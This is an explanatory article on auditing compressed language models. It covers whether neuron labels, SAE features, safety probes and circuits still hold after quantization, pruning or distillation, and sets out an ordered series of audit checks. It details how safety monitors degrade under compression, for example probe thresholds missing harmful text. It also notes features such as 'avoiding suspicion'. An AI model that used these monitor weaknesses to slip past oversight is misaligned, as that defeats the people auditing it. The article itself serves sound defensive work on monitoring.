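Korznikov and colleagues have released 35 small language models, including the one with nearly monosemantic neurons, along with checkpoints from throughout their training. Researchers could start by rounding that model's weights and testing whether its neurons still respond to the same things. They could then train one copy further with rounding and another for just as long at full precision, and compare how many features the neurons in each copy respond to.

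## What this means for auditing compressed models

Some findings about a model's internals are used in the product itself. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google has added probes to production deployments of its Gemini models. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, for example to flag harmful requests. When users run a compressed version of a model, an auditor's findings about the original are useful only if they also hold for the compressed version.

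### Three kinds of finding

An auditor may have labels for individual neurons, a set of SAE features, or a circuit that performs some task. Each depends on different things staying the same:

| Finding | What must stay the same | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron label | The neuron's position in the layer and the inputs that activate it | Distillation, structured pruning, retraining, 2-bit rounding |
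| SAE feature | The feature's direction, and a signal stronger than the noise | Distillation, magnitude pruning, coarse rounding |
| Circuit | What each component does and how the components connect | Distillation into fewer layers, pruning of components or connections |

Structured pruning can invalidate neuron labels by renumbering the neurons. If a developer deletes neuron 3 and closes the gap, the old neuron 4 becomes neuron 3, and every later label is off by one. An auditor can fix this with a list of the deleted neurons. Retraining is harder to correct for, because it can change what the remaining neurons respond to. In Frankle and Bau's ResNet-50 experiment, only a little over half of the concept detectors kept their concept after heavy pruning and retraining.

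An SAE takes a fixed number of activations as input, so one trained on the teacher can't run on a student of a different width. Equal width doesn't guarantee that it will work. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports an average AUC of 0.497, no better than guessing, for safety probes moved directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same residual stream width and number of layers. The two models were trained separately, as a teacher and student are when the student starts from random weights.

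Pruning can break a circuit even if all of its components survive, because it may remove the weights that connect them. Quantization keeps every component and connection but introduces small errors in each. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, draws the same contrast and recommends validating each kind of compression separately. In one of its pruning tests, circuits that scored higher for faithfulness to the original model tended to be worse guides to which parts to keep (correlation −0.78). Testing a circuit thoroughly in the original model therefore doesn't guarantee that pruning has kept what the model needs.

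### Unclear neurons and outdated labels

Compression can make neurons harder to interpret, and it can also make their old labels wrong. These risks need different remedies. Suppose a neuron labeled "cats" responds only to cars after compression. It is as easy to interpret as before and only needs a new label. If it instead responds to both cats and cars, the old label is still partly right, but no single label describes the neuron accurately. The auditor may then need an SAE or another method to separate its meanings.

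The average number of features per neuron can't show whether neuron labels are outdated. If every neuron in a layer exchanged its features with another neuron, the average would stay the same but every label would be wrong. Conversely, a newly trained student's neurons may have more features on average than the teacher's, but none of its labels are outdated because nobody has labeled its neurons yet.

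For an auditor who already has neuron labels, outdated labels are more dangerous than polysemantic neurons. The auditor can easily see when a neuron has no clear theme, but can't tell that a label is wrong without testing it.

### A monitor built on 20 features

Suppose an auditor has built a monitor for Gemma 2 2B on 20 SAE features, and the developer then rounds the model's weights to 6 bits. In Duan's tests of simple rounding, 51.3 percent of this model's active features kept a correlation above 0.9 with their original activations. If the 20 features are typical, about ten will stay above 0.9. The chance that all 20 do is less than one in 600,000, assuming each feature's outcome is independent of the others.

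But auditors are likely to choose features that activate strongly on the relevant text rather than choosing at random, and a high peak activation was the best single predictor of survival. If all 20 came from the quarter of features with the highest peaks, about 18 would stay above 0.9, compared with only one if they all came from the lowest quarter.

Features that matter for safety may also be unusually rare. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of how Anthropic studied its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists SAE features for "rootkit/backdoor" and "avoiding suspicion". Duan's percentages leave out the rarest features, so they may be a poor guide to features like these.

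A feature whose correlation falls to 0.8 may still be good enough for an alarm. Suppose its activation averages 0 on harmless text and 4 on harmful text, and varies around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Rounding adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.75. Within each group, the correlation between the old and new activations is then

1 / √(1 + 0.75²) = 0.8

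The noise widens both bell curves from 1 to 1.25. If the auditor chooses a new threshold for the 6-bit model, the alarm catches the following shares of harmful text:

| False alarms allowed on harmless text | Original model | 6-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 94% |
| 1% | 95% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 54% |

A correlation of 0.8 is tolerable only if people can review many false alarms. A service with ten million harmless requests a day would have 10,000 false alarms daily even if only 0.1 percent of those requests were flagged.

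Keeping the old threshold can do more harm than the noise. In the 1 percent case, the old threshold of 2.33 would triple the false alarm rate to about 3 percent. Correlation is also unaffected by changes in scale. If rounding also halved the feature's activations, the correlation would still be 0.8, but the old threshold would catch only 30 percent of harmful text. A new threshold would restore the 81 percent in the table.

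In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to DeepSeek's distilled versions of these models. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.011 on the main set of prompts. The default threshold transferred less well. On a second set of prompts, which had harmless requests that sound dangerous, the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 percent of these requests in the base models and 38 to 68 percent in the distilled ones.

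The way the monitor combines its features matters too. Suppose all 20 carry the same signal, each has a correlation of 0.8, and their noise is independent. Averaging them cancels most of the noise, so the average has a correlation of about 0.99 with its original value. If each feature detects a different kind of harm, averaging can't help, and the monitor may miss the kinds its weakest features are supposed to detect.

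### The case for auditing only the original

A thorough audit takes a lot of work, and a popular model may have many compressed versions. If most interpretations of the original model's neurons remain usable after moderate compression, auditors could reasonably spend their time on the original.

The best evidence for this comes from a second paper by the same researcher. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on 16-bit versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, both tuned to follow instructions. The probes looked for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe prompts among safe ones that resemble them. Duan then froze the probes and tested them on updated versions of the models:

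| Update | Median change in AUC | Tests in which AUC fell by 0.05 or more | Tests with AUC below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit rounding | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning of a 4-bit model (QLoRA) | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone, yet it did far more damage than quantization. None of the 840 tests on models that Duan had only quantized produced an unusable probe.

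Bakker and Louizos ran a similar test on two Qwen2.5 models. Quantization to 4 bits lowered the average AUC of ordinary probes by only 0.002 in the 7-billion-parameter model, but by 0.036 in the 3-billion-parameter model. At 8 bits, the losses were 0.003 and 0.023, respectively. Most of the loss in the smaller model came from a single layer, so an auditor might have gotten better results by probing a different layer.

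These results seem to conflict with Duan's finding that about half of Gemma's active SAE features degraded at 6 bits, but the probe studies used more careful quantization methods. A probe can also combine evidence from thousands of coordinates for the task it was trained on, whereas an SAE feature has to match its own activations from before quantization.

AUC can also change very little when an alarm gets much worse at catching harmful text under a strict limit on false alarms. In the invented example above, AUC falls only from 0.998 to 0.988, but the share of harmful text caught at the strictest limit falls from 82 percent to 54 percent.

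The probe studies test only directions in the residual stream that indicate fairly broad properties, not neuron labels or circuits. Singh and Sajjad examined neurons and saw no drastic change that would discourage quantization, but they did not test whether any neuron kept its meaning.

Auditing only the original model is easiest to justify when the developer has rounded the weights carefully and not trained the model further, and the monitor measures a broad property. It is much harder to justify after retraining, which often follows pruning. Even when a model has only been quantized, Duan recommends quick spot checks rather than exempting it from auditing.

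### An order of checks

An auditor can begin with the cheapest checks and continue only as far as the findings require:

1. Compare the activations of both versions on identical inputs.
2. Re-test the labels of a sample of neurons.
3. Repeat the causal interventions behind any claim about what a feature or circuit does.
4. Train a new SAE only if the old one fails these checks and simpler repairs don't help.

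**Comparing activations** requires no labels. The inputs should include the kind of text the audit is about, because ordinary text may rarely activate the relevant features. Each feature's average and spread are worth recording along with its correlation, because they show whether a threshold needs to change. Comparing the original model with itself tests whether the procedure adds noise. When Duan did this, every correlation was 1, so it added none.

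Standard interpretability software can examine a quantized model if only the weights are rounded. Duan rounded the weights and stored them as ordinary floating-point numbers, which such software can read. This method leaves out the effects of rounding the activations, so auditing a service that also rounds those requires a copy that does the same.

If a feature or probe stops working after compression, its direction may have moved. An auditor can run the original and compressed models on the same unlabeled text, fit a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the old probe to the mapped activations. In Duan's tests, 111 of 216 probes needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. The standard was fairly lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.7.

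Bakker and Louizos offer another option when the student's width differs from the teacher's. They describe each input by the angles between its activations and those of a shared set of example inputs. With 300 examples, the description is a list of 300 angles, whatever the model's size. On average, probes that use these angles kept at least 85 percent of their advantage over guessing when the researchers moved them between independently trained models.

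Some probes transferred poorly. One that predicts whether a math solution will be correct fell to an AUC of about 0.52 on gpt-oss-20b, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. Auditors therefore still need some labeled examples from the student to check that a transferred probe works.

**Re-testing labels** means showing the neuron new inputs with and without the labeled property, including some that activate it only weakly. If 60 randomly chosen labels all still fit, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of all labels no longer fit. Neurons with weak activations are worth sampling separately, because rounding noise is more likely to affect them.

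The auditor should test the same labels on the original model, since some may never have fit well, and count both the labels that fit worse after compression and those that fit better. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports that across 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original on some task, the number of answers that changed was about five times the net change in accuracy, because gains and losses canceled out. Labels could behave the same way. If six of 60 stop fitting and six poor ones improve, the average score may not change.

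Checking that a compressed model gives the same answers is also no substitute for examining its internals. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) compared full-precision and quantized image classifiers using heat maps and estimates of which parts of an image mattered. Accuracy was not a reliable sign that these explanations had stayed the same.

Auditors need to **repeat interventions** after compression because a feature can stay active on the same inputs after it has stopped affecting the model's output. In the pruning study by Borobia and colleagues, the measured effect of removing one feature fell from about 0.70 to 0.27 in Gemma 3 after Wanda removed 30 percent of the weights, but rose from 0.50 to 0.57 in Llama. Errors in the SAEs' reconstructions may explain much of these changes, so auditors should measure those errors separately.

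Auditors should run both of the tests that Gao and colleagues used on a circuit, keeping only the circuit and removing only the circuit. Haskins and Adams ran similar tests on the circuits that continue a series of numbers in GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2. Keeping only the circuit reduced each model's preference for the correct number by about a fifth, while removing it eliminated the preference. They had found each model's circuit separately, whereas an audit should check whether the original circuit, or its closest counterpart, still passes in the compressed model.

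Haskins and Adams also propose a quicker alignment score:

A = average of S · (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

The average runs over the teacher's attention heads and feed-forward layers. S is the similarity between each of these components and its closest match in the student. I_T and I_S are the influences of the teacher component and its match on the task, scaled so that the most influential component in each model has a value of 1.

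A high score can be misleading. The two models scored 0.940 on number words, almost as high as their 0.945 on digits. Yet judging by the published averages, the student gave a wrong word about five times the probability of the correct one. The scaling also hides how much a model relies on its components overall. If removing each component did twice as much damage in the student as in the teacher, the influence scores would be identical. The score may help a developer choose among several students, but it can't replace the interventions.

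**Training a new SAE** comes last because it is resource-intensive and doesn't preserve the old set of features. Even two SAEs trained on the same model learn many different features, so the auditor would have to label the new features and work out which ones match the old ones. A new threshold or a linear map may solve the problem without this work. The old SAE can't be used on a student with a different width, so the auditor has to go straight to this step or use other methods.

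### Which version do published audits describe?

An auditor can compare a compressed model with a previously audited one only if it is clear which version was audited. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, are prominent examples of the use of interpretability in safety assessments. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic reports that its alignment assessment included experiments with several interpretability methods, among them attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another. Anthropic says the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) also draws on interpretability analyses.

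For Claude Mythos Preview, *White-Box Interpretability* describes an SAE trained on a middle layer of "a post-training snapshot". This description gives the model's stage of training but not its numerical precision, and a developer can store the same snapshot at 16, 8 or 4 bits.

Open-weight model cards, such as those for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, often state the precision of the weights. But the cards describe the released files and don't show which version an auditor interpreted.

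Research papers can be more explicit. Tsatsos writes that the models with 32 billion parameters ran at 4 bits to fit in memory, and the others at 16 bits. Readers can see that the results for the largest models come from quantized versions and don't compare them with the originals. A system card could include the same information in one sentence.

No one appears to have surveyed how often system cards or outside evaluators' reports state the precision of the models whose internals they examine. Singh audited 16 eligible claims, from papers, model cards and vendors' documentation, that a compressed model performs as well as its original. None came with a numerical limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equivalent, or with the individual answers on the tasks in question. Five came with too little information for a numerical assessment. Singh calls the claims insufficiently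 supported but doesn't call any of them false. The claims concern the models' outputs, which are easier to compare than their internals.

Research on the internals of quantized models is also "fragmented", according to Zhou and colleagues, who list separate studies of refusals, truthfulness and the accidental recovery of knowledge that developers had tried to remove. The recovered knowledge shows why it matters which version is audited, because an audit of the original model could correctly conclude that the knowledge was inaccessible, even if quantization later made it accessible again.

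Outside auditors who can see only a service's outputs may not be able to tell which version of a model it runs. *AgentProv* (2026) compares three tests of whether a served model matches a full-precision reference. All three accepted 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as the original. At 4 bits, two tests rejected both models, while AgentProv's own test rejected only Llama.

A rejection doesn't prove that the provider has compressed the model. When the researchers added instructions for using tools to six unchanged models, AgentProv's test wrongly rejected two of them, and the two other tests rejected four and all six. An auditor who needs to know the precision will usually have to get it from the provider.
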